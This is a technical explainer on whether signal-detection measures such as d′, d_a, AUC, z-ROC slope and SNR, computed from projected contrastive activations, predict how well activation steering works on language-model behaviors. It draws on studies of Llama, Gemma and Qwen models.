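# When signal detection assumptions hold for concept separability in language model activations

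## Contrastive activations and the signal detection model

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior without retraining it. While the model runs, a researcher adds a fixed vector to its internal state, which shifts its answers toward or away from a trait, such as flattering the user or favoring quick rewards. The method works well for some traits and badly for others, and the only sure way to find out whether it works for a given trait is to try it layer by layer at several strengths.

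Several research groups now use a test that takes fewer resources. They record the model's internal states on examples of the trait and of its opposite, then measure how far apart the two sets of states are relative to their spread. They call this number d′ ("d-prime"), a term from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to describe how an observer tells a signal from noise. In the simplest version of that theory, both sets follow bell curves of the same width, but a language model's internal states may not.

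### A contrastive pair

Much of the steering literature uses Llama 2 7B Chat, a model that Meta released in 2023. The model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, or single letters) and passes them through 32 layers. At each token position it keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. An activation is the state of this list at one layer and one token position, or equivalently a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each possible next token.

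Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses multiple-choice questions such as whether to wait a week for 100 dollars (option A) or take 10 dollars now (option B). The target behavior is "myopic reward", a preference for the smaller, earlier payment, so B is the answer that shows it. Braun runs the question through the model twice, once with each answer filled in, and records the activation after layer 13 at the answer letter.

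The two texts form a contrastive pair, which consists of the same prompt with two completions, only one of which shows the target behavior. The text ending in B gives a positive activation, and the text ending in A gives a negative one. The researcher supplies both answers and the model doesn't choose between them at this stage, so the activations record how the model represents a text that contains a given answer.

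A single pair is not much use, because A and B differ as letters as well as in what they stand for. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) could always separate the activations on such questions by letter, whether or not the activations also separated by behavior. The remedy is to collect many pairs and vary which letter stands for the behavior, which is why Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomize the letters in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. Averaging then removes most of the letter's effect from the difference between the groups, but each activation still reflects its letter.

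### Steering along the difference in means

With N pairs in hand, the researcher subtracts each negative activation from its positive partner and averages:

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean positive and mean negative activations at the chosen layer, and v is the difference-in-means vector. The second equality shows that v does not depend on how the positive and negative examples are paired. About 150 pairs are enough for a stable direction on most behaviors. Braun checked this by comparing vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs, and used 250 pairs in the main experiments.

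To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at the same layer while the model is answering a new question:

h → h + λv

The multiplier λ sets the steering strength, and a negative λ steers the model away from the behavior. Panickssery and colleagues introduced this method as Contrastive Activation Addition and applied it at every token position after the user's prompt. They prompted Llama 2 for an opinion on eating only dessert at every meal. Adding the sycophancy vector produced a response that called this a great idea, while subtracting it produced one that did not recommend the diet.

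The multiple-choice results were more uneven. On questions about corrigibility (whether the model accepts being modified), the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at λ = 1 and 0.45 at λ = −1. For sycophancy, the average probability was 0.63 without steering, 0.60 at λ = 1 and 0.56 at λ = −1, so adding the vector slightly reduced the behavior it was meant to increase. In a sweep over all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, steering had the strongest effects at layer 13 and its neighbors.

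Comparing behaviors calls for a single measure of how well steering works. Tan and colleagues start from the model's preference on one test question x, the logit of the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the answer that does not:

m(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

They prefer this difference to a probability because it should respond more linearly to changes in the activations. They compute its mean over the test questions at seven values of the multiplier λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fit a straight line. The slope is the steerability of the behavior. A slope of 1 means that raising λ by one adds one unit to the mean logit difference, which multiplies the odds of the target answer over its rival by about 2.7 on a question that follows the average. A slope near zero means that the vector has little effect on average, and a negative slope means that raising λ makes the target answer less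 likely relative to its rival on average.

Because steerability is an average, it can hide anti-steerable examples, which are inputs on which steering moves the model away from the target behavior. If two thirds of the questions had a slope of 2 and the remaining third a slope of −1, the behavior would have a steerability of 1 even though steering pushed a third of the answers the wrong way. Tan and colleagues identify anti-steerable examples by a negative slope on the individual question. In several of their 40 datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. On some datasets, including myopic reward, the individual slopes fell into two clusters.

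Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) use a slightly different definition in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, where an example is anti-steerable if steering at λ = 1 lowers m compared with no steering. The two definitions agree when m changes linearly with λ. By their definition, about a third of all examples across 36 datasets were anti-steerable, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

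### Projecting onto one line

The vector v also supplies a ruler. A line through μ⁻ and μ⁺ runs in the steering direction, and any activation has a nearest point on it. Braun gives each activation a coordinate on this line, the projected score κ:

κ(a) = 2 (a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²,  where μ = (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2

The dot product keeps only the part of the activation that lies along v. Each group's mean lies half of v away from the midpoint μ, so the factor of 2 makes κ equal 1 at the positive mean μ⁺ and −1 at the negative mean. Steering an activation by adding λv raises its κ by 2λ, so steering the whole negative group with λ = 1 moves its mean to the positive mean.

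A dataset of 250 pairs thus becomes two lists of 250 numbers, one with a mean of −1 and the other with a mean of +1. Since the means are always 2 apart, separation depends only on how the scores scatter around them. If both lists are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.5, the means are four standard deviations apart and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, the means are one standard deviation apart and many negative scores lie above many positive ones.

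### Signal and noise

Signal detection theory uses the same picture, two overlapping distributions on a line, to describe an observer making yes-or-no decisions. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) explains the theory using the example of airport security officers. An officer looks at an X-ray image and forms an overall impression of how suspicious the bag is, which the theory treats as a single number called the evidence. The evidence from harmless bags follows the noise distribution, and the evidence from bags with a prohibited item follows the signal distribution, which has a higher mean. The officer sets a threshold, called the criterion, and sends a bag for a second search whenever the evidence exceeds it.

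The hit rate H is the share of dangerous bags that the officer stops, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless bags that the officer stops. Lowering the criterion raises both. Plotting H against F for every position of the criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the officer cannot tell the two kinds of bag apart, the curve is a diagonal line. A better officer's curve bows toward the upper left corner. The curve depends only on the two distributions, but any single point on it also reflects how cautious the officer is.

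The equal-variance Gaussian model is the most common way to recover the first from the second. It takes both distributions to be normal with the same standard deviation. Take that standard deviation as the unit, put the noise mean at 0 and the signal mean at d′, and let c be the criterion. Then

H = Φ(d′ − c) and F = Φ(−c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Writing z for the inverse of Φ turns these into z(H) = d′ − c and z(F) = −c. Subtracting one from the other removes the criterion:

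d′ = z(H) − z(F)

WISE's online statistics tutorial *Signal Detection* compares two people on a memory test. Anita has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, and Bob has 0.68 and 0.09. The formula gives about 1.8 for both (1.28 + 0.52 for Anita and 0.47 + 1.34 for Bob), so their rates differ only because Anita is more willing to say yes.

That conclusion depends on the two distributions having equal widths. If the noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the signal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, then a criterion of 0.5 gives a z(H) of 0.5 and a z(F) of −1, so the formula returns 1.5. Lowering the criterion to 0 changes the result to 1.0, although neither distribution has changed. Sterchi and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They asked 31 officers to inspect images first normally and then with instructions to stop bags more readily,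 and d′ fell under the second instruction.

In a second experiment, 124 officers rated their confidence in each decision, and the researchers used these ratings to reconstruct the ROC curve. Under the equal-variance model, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with a slope of 1. The officers' slope was about 0.5. If both distributions are normal, the slope equals the noise standard deviation divided by the signal standard deviation, so the evidence from dangerous bags was about twice as spread out as the evidence from harmless ones. One plausible reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others.

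### Hidden evidence and recorded scores

Psychologists can't observe a person's evidence directly, so they infer its distribution from responses, which often provide too little information. Lages (2024) points out in *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses* that a model with unequal variances has three unknowns for each participant (the distance between the means, the criterion and the width of the signal distribution), while a simple yes-or-no experiment yields only a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Researchers often assume equal variance to avoid collecting more data. When they do collect more, the assumption frequently fails. In recognition memory, the variance estimated from ROC curves is usually around 1.3 times as large for studied items as for new ones, according to *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental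 processes*.

Some work on language models looks only at their answers, as psychologists do with human subjects. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied when models decide to use a tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples. To separate ability from readiness to act on such benchmarks, they applied the equal-variance formula to each model's hit and false-alarm rates.

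With projected activations, the researcher can observe every value of the "evidence" directly. Scores from the negative examples serve as noise, and scores from the positive examples serve as signal. The researcher can compute both standard deviations, draw both histograms, and trace the whole ROC curve by trying every threshold. They can also check whether the scores are Gaussian and whether the two groups have equal spread. Because the scores are available, steering papers don't need to calculate separation from z(H) and z(F), and they don't. Instead, they divide the distance between the means by a combination of the two standard deviations and label the result d′, although signal detection theorists call this measure d_a.

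The comparison with psychology also has a drawback. An officer's evidence is by definition whatever the officer bases the decision on, but the model's answers may also depend on directions other than the κ axis. A researcher draws that axis through two averages, using the same activations that are then projected onto it. An accurate description of the two histograms can therefore be a poor guide to the effect of adding the vector.

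Researchers already use such numbers to decide where to steer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) computes κ scores for five behaviors in three newer models and ranks the layers by d′. Testing 22 layers at five strengths each takes 110 steered runs per behavior, while testing only the top one or three layers takes 5 or 15. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) compares steerability with several measures of separation across 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

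A d′ value can be inaccurate and still be useful for ranking behaviors and layers. If unequal spreads or non-normal shapes distorted every d′ by the same proportion, the ranking would not change, but if they distorted some more than others, a researcher could choose the wrong behavior or layer to steer. The question is therefore when d′ summarizes the two distributions well enough to judge which behaviors and layers can be steered.

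## What d′, d_a and AUC measure and what each assumes

The number that steering papers report as d′ needs fewer assumptions than the d′ of signal detection theory, because it is a different measure. Braun and colleagues brought it into the steering literature as a "discriminability index", and both Braun and Hundia and colleagues write it as

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the positive and negative projected scores, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations.

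### The steering formula is d_a

If the two distributions have different standard deviations, the original d′ has no shared standard deviation to use as its unit, so the analyst has to choose a substitute. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (Das and Geisler, 2020) compares several. Simpson and Fitter (1973) used the root mean square of the two standard deviations, which gives d_a. Egan and Clarke used the ordinary average, which gives d_e, and Grey and Morgan used the geometric mean. The steering papers also divide by the root mean square, so their formula is d_a under another name. When the standard deviations are equal, all of these indices reduce to d′.

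The choice among these measures matters only when the standard deviations differ greatly. With means 2 apart and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.32, d_a is 2.00, d_e is 2.19 and the geometric version is 2.46. d_a is the lowest of the three whenever the standard deviations differ, because it divides by their root mean square, which gives more weight to the larger one.

On the κ scale, d_a for the training data is 2 divided by the root-mean-square spread, so a spread of 0.65 gives a d_a of about 3.1. The absolute value in the formula has no effect on the training data, but it can mislead on new data. If new positive examples scored below new negative ones along the direction, the formula would still return a positive number.

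Bhattarai and Alhanai use a close relative, which they call the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

The trace (tr) of a covariance matrix Σ is the sum of the variances over all dimensions. For scores on a single line, SNR equals d_a²/2. In the full activation space, the denominator also includes variance perpendicular to v, which the projection onto the κ axis discards. If d_a were 2 on the line and the activations had the same variance along each of 99 other perpendicular directions, SNR would fall from 2 to 0.02.

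Projecting activations onto one direction can also hide how separable the groups are. Suppose the activations have two coordinates with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the group means differ by 2 in the first coordinate only. Along the line through the means, d′ is 2. Das and Geisler's formula for correlated dimensions gives 3.3, which a linear classifier can reach by using the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. A low d_a therefore means the groups overlap along the steering direction, but they may still be easy to tell apart along another.

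### From d_a to AUC

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive score exceeds a randomly chosen negative one, as *A placement-value based approach to concave ROC analysis* (2024) explains. If both sets of scores are normal, d_a determines this probability. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives the short proof. Draw a positive score X₊ and a negative score X₋ independently, and let D = X₊ − X₋. The difference of two independent normal variables is normal, its mean is μ₊ − μ₋, and its variance is the sum σ₊² + σ₋². The positive score wins whenever D is above zero, so

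AUC = P(D > 0) = Φ((μ₊ − μ₋) / √(σ₊² + σ₋²))

The square root is √2 times the root-mean-square standard deviation. Substituting the definition of d_a gives

AUC = Φ(d_a/√2), or equivalently d_a = √2 · z(AUC)

A d_a of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, a d_a of 2 to 0.92 and a d_a of 3 to 0.98. The proof does not assume that σ₊ equals σ₋, so the link between the steering formula and AUC needs normality but not equal variance. According to Das and Geisler, Simpson and Fitter preferred d_a to its rivals because of this link, which describes the performance of an observer who receives one item of each kind and picks the one with the higher score.

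The independent draws matter for contrastive pairs because the two scores in a pair share a prompt. AUC compares a positive score from one prompt with a negative score from any other, and d_a also ignores the pairing. If AUC is 0.92, both standard deviations are 1, and the two scores in a pair have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference within a pair is only 0.4. The positive score then exceeds its partner 99.9% of the time. Much of the spread that d_a divides by may therefore come from differences between prompts.

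Normality matters more than equal variance here. If two normal distributions have means of −1 and +1 and standard deviations of 1, replacing every score x with eˣ preserves the order of the scores, so AUC remains 0.92. But the new distributions have long right tails, and the formula for d_a gives 0.92 instead of 2. Converting that d_a to AUC with the equation above would give 0.74.

Even when the distributions are not normal, d_a gives a lower bound on AUC. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, implies that AUC is at least d_a²/(d_a² + 2) whatever their shapes. A d_a of 2 therefore guarantees an AUC of only 0.67, and a d_a of 4 guarantees 0.89.

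The equation also provides a simple check on the normal model, since √2 · z(AUC) and the d_a computed from means and standard deviations should agree. Published values sometimes fail a similar check. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) treats three language models as observers answering trivia questions and uses the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the evidence that the answer is correct. At a sampling temperature of 1, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an AUC of 0.773 and a reported d_a of 1.39, but two normal distributions with that AUC would have a d_a of 1.06. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the reported d_a is 1.97 and the value implied by the AUC is 0.80. Possible causes include non-normal evidence and coarse binning of the scores, which Cacioli warns makes the Mistral estimates unreliable.

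### What equal variance adds

When scores are normally distributed, d_a and AUC don't show how the total variance is divided between positives and negatives. For example, three hypothetical datasets each have class means of −1 and +1 and variances that sum to 2. The two variances are equal in the first dataset, the positives have a much larger variance in the second, and the negatives do in the third, but d_a and AUC are the same for all three.

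| | Equal spread | Wide positives | Wide negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (negative, positive) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.32 | 1.32, 0.5 |
| d_a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff for a 1% false-alarm rate | κ = 1.33 | κ = 0.16 | κ = 2.08 |
| Positives above that cutoff | 37% | 74% | 2% |
| z(H) − z(F) at that cutoff | 2.00 | 2.96 | 0.17 |

A monitor that may flag only 1% of negative examples would catch three quarters of the positives in one dataset and almost none in another. In both, the cutoff is above the mean of the negatives by 2.33 times their standard deviation. The negatives in the first dataset are tightly clustered, so the cutoff is well below the mean of the positives. In the second, the negatives are widely spread, so the cutoff is above the mean of the positives by more than twice the positives' standard deviation.

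With equal variance, this cannot happen. The hit rate at any false-alarm rate F is

H = Φ(d′ + z(F))

so d′ alone fixes the whole ROC curve. Two layers with the same d′ have the same hit rate at every false-alarm rate, and a layer with a higher d′ is better at all of them. With unequal variances, one layer can be better at strict cutoffs and the other at lenient ones.

Equal variance also guarantees a single best cutoff. The logarithm of the ratio of the positive density to the negative density at a score κ is then 2κ/σ², so a higher score is always stronger evidence for the positive group. With equal numbers in both groups, the best cutoff is the midpoint, κ = 0. In the dataset with wide negatives, sufficiently high scores are evidence for the negative group instead. A score of 3 is four standard deviations above the positive mean but only about three above the negative mean, and it is roughly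 twelve times as likely to come from a negative example.

This reversal changes the shape of the ROC curve. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes that the curve for two normal distributions is concave, bowing upward along its whole length, only if their variances are equal. With wide negatives, the curve dips below the diagonal at false-alarm rates under about 0.75%, so a cutoff that strict flags a larger share of negatives than of positives, even though the AUC is 0.92.

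Steering the negative group at λ = 1 gives it the same mean as the positives along the κ axis, but the same distribution only if the variances are equal. If we simplify by assuming that a model's answer changes when κ crosses zero, steering the negative examples at λ = 1 would leave 16% of them on the wrong side when the spreads are equal, 2% when the positives have the wider spread and 22% when the negatives do.

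### The z-ROC

The plot of z(H) against z(F), called the z-ROC, shows the difference in spread that d_a conceals. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, explain its shape by treating both quantities as distances from the cutoff c to a mean, each in units of its own distribution's standard deviation:

z(F) = (μ₋ − c)/σ₋ and z(H) = (μ₊ − c)/σ₊

Moving the cutoff by a given amount changes z(F) by that amount over σ₋, and z(H) by the same amount over σ₊. The slope is therefore σ₋/σ₊, the SD ratio. Eliminating c gives the full line:

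z(H) = a + b · z(F), with intercept a = (μ₊ − μ₋)/σ₊ and slope b = σ₋/σ₊

*An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) calls the resulting family of curves binormal. Unlike a single index, the pair (a, b) determines the whole curve. It is (2, 1) for the dataset with equal spread, (1.51, 0.38) for wide positives and (4, 2.65) for wide negatives. Substituting a and b into the definition of d_a gives

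d_a = a · √(2/(1 + b²))

which returns 2 in all three cases. Given the slope, one hit rate and one false-alarm rate are enough, because a = z(H) − b · z(F). The slope must multiply z(F). Cacioli defines the ratio in the same way, as noise over signal, but prints a formula that multiplies z(H) by it, which is correct only for the inverse ratio. With wide positives and a 1% false-alarm rate, the printed version would return 3.4 instead of 2.

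Applying the equal-variance formula when the slope is not 1 can also create a false correlation between sensitivity and bias. In an example from decidables' interactive tutorial *Unequal Variance*, this correlation appears across several conditions that differ only in their criteria.

In psychology, even the slope can be interpreted in more than one way, because researchers usually build the z-ROC from confidence ratings. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer whose evidence had equal variance but whose confidence ratings were noisier after "no" answers than after "yes" answers. Fitting an unequal-variance model to the simulated data gave a slope of 0.75. Projected activations avoid this problem because their z-ROC does not depend on confidence ratings.

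A z-ROC can be straight even when the scores are not normal, because the curve depends only on their order. Applying eˣ to the scores leaves the z-ROC unchanged, with a slope of 1, but the transformed scores have an SD ratio of 0.14. For projected scores, it is worth computing both the slope and the SD ratio, because a disagreement between them shows that the scores are not normal.

### Two cutoffs and the Bayes-optimal index

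An ideal classifier assigns each score to the group with the higher density at that point. If both groups are normal and equally common, Das and Geisler show that it should choose the wider group, with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w, over the narrower one (μ_n, σ_n) whenever

((x − μ_n)/σ_n)² − ((x − μ_w)/σ_w)² + 2 ln(σ_n/σ_w) > 0

This is a quadratic in x, so the two densities cross at two points. The narrower group has the higher density between them, and the wider group does outside them. In the dataset with wide positives, the best rule therefore labels a score positive if it is above −0.17 or below −2.49, where almost none of the tightly clustered negatives fall.

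The average error rate of this rule is the Bayes error, the lowest that any classifier can reach with these scores. Das and Geisler turn it into an index on the same scale as d′:

d_b = −2 · z(Bayes error)

d_b is the distance between two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 that overlap as much as the actual distributions do. It is defined for distributions of any shape. With equal spread, the Bayes error is 15.9% and d_b is 2. When either the positives or the negatives have the wider spread, the error is 11.7% and d_b is 2.38. Judged by d_b, d_a understates how well the scores separate the groups in the two datasets with unequal spread. Using only the cutoff at −0.17, instead of both cutoffs, raises the error from 11.7% to just 11.8%.

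For normal scores on one line, Das and Geisler find that d_a ≤ d_e ≤ d_b. When the means are far apart, d_e approaches d_b, and d_a is about 5% lower than both if one standard deviation is twice the other. This gap approaches 30% as one standard deviation becomes negligible next to the other. They also dispute Simpson and Fitter's reason for choosing d_a, because an observer who sees one item of each kind should compare likelihood ratios, and with unequal variances the item with the larger score does not always have the larger ratio.

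For steering, though, a higher d_b is not necessarily more useful than d_a. Suppose the groups had the same mean but standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.32. A classifier could still use the difference in spread, and d_b would be about 1.16. The difference-in-means vector would be zero, so there would be nothing to steer with, and d_a would correctly be zero too.

### Overlap and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

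Braun defines two more measures that do not assume normal scores. The overlap coefficient is the area shared by the two density curves, from 0 for complete separation to 1 for identical distributions. When the groups are equally common, it is twice the Bayes error, so it carries the same information as d_b. Both are awkward to estimate from a few hundred scores, because the researcher must smooth or bin the scores, and the result depends on the method chosen.

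The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, D, avoids this step. It is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions. When the groups are in the expected order, this equals the largest value of H − F at any cutoff. On a balanced dataset, the best single cutoff classifies a share (1 + D)/2 of the examples correctly. With equal spread, D is 0.68 and the best cutoff is right 84% of the time. In the other two datasets, D is 0.76 and the best cutoff is right 88% of the time.

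Overlap, KS and d_b all distinguish equal from unequal spread in this example, but none shows which group is wider. The dataset with wide positives and the one with wide negatives are mirror images, so they have identical values on all three measures, although their hit rates at a 1% false-alarm rate are 74% and 2% respectively.

In the table below, the last column gives the values for equal spread, wide positives and wide negatives, in that order.

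| Measure | Assumptions | Blind spots | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ from one cutoff, z(H) − z(F) | Normal scores with equal variance | Depends on the cutoff if the variances differ | 2.00, 2.96, 0.17 (at 1% false alarms) |
| d_a from means and standard deviations | None to compute it; normal scores to convert it to AUC | Which group is wider, the shape of the distributions, the pairing of examples | 2, 2, 2 |
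| AUC | None | Performance at a particular cutoff; any further separation once the groups no longer overlap | 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 |
| z-ROC intercept and slope | Scores that are normal, or that some order-preserving transformation would make normal | Separate clusters within a group | (2, 1), (1.51, 0.38), (4, 2.65) |
| Bayes-optimal index d_b | None in principle; estimates need a model of the densities or a choice of bins | Which group is wider, and whether the means differ at all | 2.00, 2.38, 2.38 |
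| Overlap coefficient | Same as d_b | Same as d_b | 0.32, 0.23, 0.23 |
| KS statistic | None | Every cutoff except the best one | 0.68, 0.76, 0.76 |
| SNR over all dimensions | None to compute it | Mixes spread along the steering direction with spread in every other direction | 2, 2, 2 (if computed on the κ axis alone) |

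## The view that one standardized distance is enough

Researchers who steer language models mostly use d_a to decide whether a behavior is worth trying to steer and at which layer to add the vector. Both decisions only require d_a to rank the options roughly correctly, and calculating it takes almost no extra compute because the researcher has already recorded the activations to build the vector. Its users therefore defend it by how well it predicts steering, rather than by arguing that projected scores are normal with equal spread.

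### Choosing a behavior

Braun and colleagues tested d_a on Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. Their 36 multiple-choice datasets cover personality traits, political and religious views, and potentially dangerous behaviors such as a willingness to manipulate people. For each dataset they computed d_a from the training activations and measured steering on 500 other questions. Datasets with a higher d_a had larger average steering effects and fewer anti-steerable examples.

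Braun's thesis compares d_a with three outcomes across the same datasets: the dataset's steerability rank, the average change in the logit difference at λ = 1, and the share of anti-steerable examples. Spearman's coefficient, which compares rankings instead of raw values, was statistically significant for all three. Significance alone doesn't show that d_a predicts these outcomes well. With 36 datasets, a coefficient of about 0.33 reaches the 5% level, and a predictor that weak would put roughly four in ten pairs of behaviors in the wrong order.

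At one extreme, the projected scores for a dataset about accepting neutral changes to one's goals form two narrow peaks near −1 and +1. At the other, the scores for a dataset about average utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the highest average well-being) range from about −6 to 6, and the two groups overlap heavily. Steering at λ = 1 raises every score by 2, which moves nearly all the negative activations into the positive group in the first dataset but is small compared with the spread of scores in the second. Braun expects a link because one constant shift can move most negative examples across the boundary only if they start out close together.

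A good predictor would help researchers identify in advance the datasets where steering works best. In the workshop paper by Braun and colleagues, steering raised the logit difference by an average of 2.74 on the six most steerable datasets, compared with 1.30 across all 36. The share of anti-steerable examples, which steering pushes the wrong way, was 17.5% on those six and about a third across all 36, so picking out the six in advance would roughly halve it.

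Better training prompts do not seem to solve the problem either. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt, some of which added an instruction to show the behavior or five examples of it. Vectors for the same behavior often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. But no prompt type clearly beat the others, and datasets that steered well with one type tended to steer well with the rest. If steerability depends mainly on the behavior and much less on the wording, it makes sense to look for one number per behavior.

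### Why d_a and not AUC

Braun's thesis reports that d_a correlated significantly with AUC, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the overlap coefficient across the 36 datasets. Braun prefers d_a because it still changes with the margin between two groups that no longer overlap, while the other three measures stop changing once every positive score exceeds every negative one.

Suppose the scores are normal and have a standard deviation of 0.4 at one layer and 0.2 at another. Then d_a is 5 at the first layer and 10 at the second. The first layer's AUC is already 0.9998. With 250 positive and 250 negative scores, only about 13 of the 62,500 positive-negative pairs would be in the wrong order, and a different sample of questions could easily have none.

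Values this high occur in the multiple-choice experiments of Hundia and colleagues, where the highest d_a at any layer was between 7.6 and 10.0 for myopic reward, depending on the model, and between 5.0 and 6.0 for corrigibility and hallucination. If several layers separate the groups completely, they all tie for the highest AUC, and a researcher who can steer at only one layer needs another way to choose among them.

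It is less clear whether the extra margin helps predict steering. Braun's check compared the separability measures with one another but did not test which one best predicts steerability. It found that d_a gives a similar ordering to the others on these datasets, which suggests that the choice of measure matters little there and gives only weak support for preferring d_a.

The choice of projection direction seems to matter more than the choice of measure. Braun also projected the activations onto the direction that a logistic regression classifier learned, and onto the direction from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which accounts for how the activations vary as well as for their means. The d_a values along the steering vector correlated significantly with those along the logistic regression direction, but not with those along the LDA direction. Along the LDA direction, even the less steerable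 datasets mostly separated without overlap, and d_a changed little across the middle of the steerability ranking.

Braun nevertheless concludes that separation predicts steering whichever direction the researcher uses. The LDA result fits that conclusion badly, but it fits the narrower claim that d_a is informative along the direction the researcher will steer. LDA also had only 1,000 activations to separate in 4,096 dimensions, which is easy whether or not the behavior has a clear representation.

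### A ratio that counts every dimension

Bhattarai and Alhanai ran the broadest test. They used six models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets (26 on personas, seven on safety and five on truthfulness). They built each vector and computed its separability on half of a dataset, then measured steerability on the other half. They did this at every layer, so each combination of dataset and layer gave one observation.

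Their signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), unlike d_a, also counts variance perpendicular to the steering vector. If *s* is the share of the total variance that lies along the steering vector, then

SNR = s · d_a² / 2

SNR and d_a therefore rank two layers the same way if *s* is the same at both. Results for SNR support d_a only to the extent that *s* varies little, and Bhattarai and Alhanai did not test d_a.

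The extra variance has a plausible bearing on steering, because it makes the vector less accurate. Suppose the researcher averages n positive and n negative activations, all independent. The expected squared error in the difference between the two averages is (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)/n. Dividing this by the squared length of the true difference gives 1/(n · SNR), if SNR uses the true means. When the error is spread over many dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to the true direction, so

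cosine similarity to the true direction ≈ 1 / √(1 + 1/(n · SNR))

With 400 pairs, the cosine is about 0.94 at an SNR of 0.02 and about 0.67 at an SNR of 0.002. SNR therefore describes how precisely the data determine the steering vector, while d_a describes how much the groups overlap along it.

Within each of the six models, the Pearson correlation between SNR and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, and the Spearman correlation was between 0.62 and 0.79. More elaborate descriptions of the activations did no better, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a simple working measure. Manifold capacity, which reflects how few random dimensions are enough to keep the two groups linearly separable, had Pearson correlations of 0.47 to 0.76. The intrinsic dimension of the differences between paired activations had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.39. The average cosine similarity between each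 pair's difference and the steering vector came closest to SNR, at 0.63 to 0.82.

Pooling datasets and layers could produce such correlations even if SNR did not help in choosing a behavior. For example, middle layers might have both high SNR and high steerability for every behavior. Bhattarai and Alhanai therefore subtracted each layer's average from both quantities and correlated the remainders, which matches the problem of choosing a behavior at a given layer. Across all models, the Pearson correlation was 0.74 and the Spearman correlation was 0.72.

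Choosing a layer for a given behavior calls for the opposite control, removing the average for each dataset. With this control, the Pearson correlation was again 0.74, but the Spearman correlation fell to 0.56. In individual models, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.43 for Qwen 3 14B to 0.70 for Llama 3.2 3B. A large gap between the two coefficients can arise when a few layers with very high values fit the trend and the rest are poorly ordered. That would be enough to find a strong layer, but not to rank all of them.

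The length of the vector is another possible confound, because a longer vector raises SNR and also pushes the activations farther for the same λ, which tends to raise steerability. To test whether length alone explained the result, Bhattarai and Alhanai correlated steerability separately with the squared length and with the total variance on the persona datasets. The ratio generally predicted steerability better than either part, with Qwen 3 4B as the only exception, so dividing by the spread does add information.

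However, their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because neighboring layers have similar activations and so the observations from one dataset are far from independent. The interval for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, runs from 0.65 to 0.74.

### The synthetic test

To find out why SNR predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known true direction, v₀. Each activation was a multiple of v₀ plus a random selection of other features, which acted as noise. The multiple was larger on average in positive examples than in negative ones. They varied the number of dimensions, the number of active noise features, how closely features could point in the same direction, and the gap between the two averages. They did 6,000 runs with 400 pairs each.

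SNR had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with recovery, the cosine similarity between the estimated vector and v₀. Its correlation was −0.33 with the number of active noise features and close to zero with the similarity between features. The median correlation between SNR and recovery within a single configuration was 0.92, so the main result did not come from pooling very different configurations. Bhattarai and Alhanai conclude that SNR predicts steering because it tracks how well the difference in means recovers the direction the model uses for the behavior.

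A high correlation is unsurprising given the formula for the cosine similarity. With a fixed number of pairs, recovery depends almost entirely on SNR as long as the two group means differ only along v₀, which the experiment guarantees. In a language model, the positive and negative examples may also differ in tone, length or topic. A precise estimate of the combined difference would then have a high SNR without being the right direction for steering.

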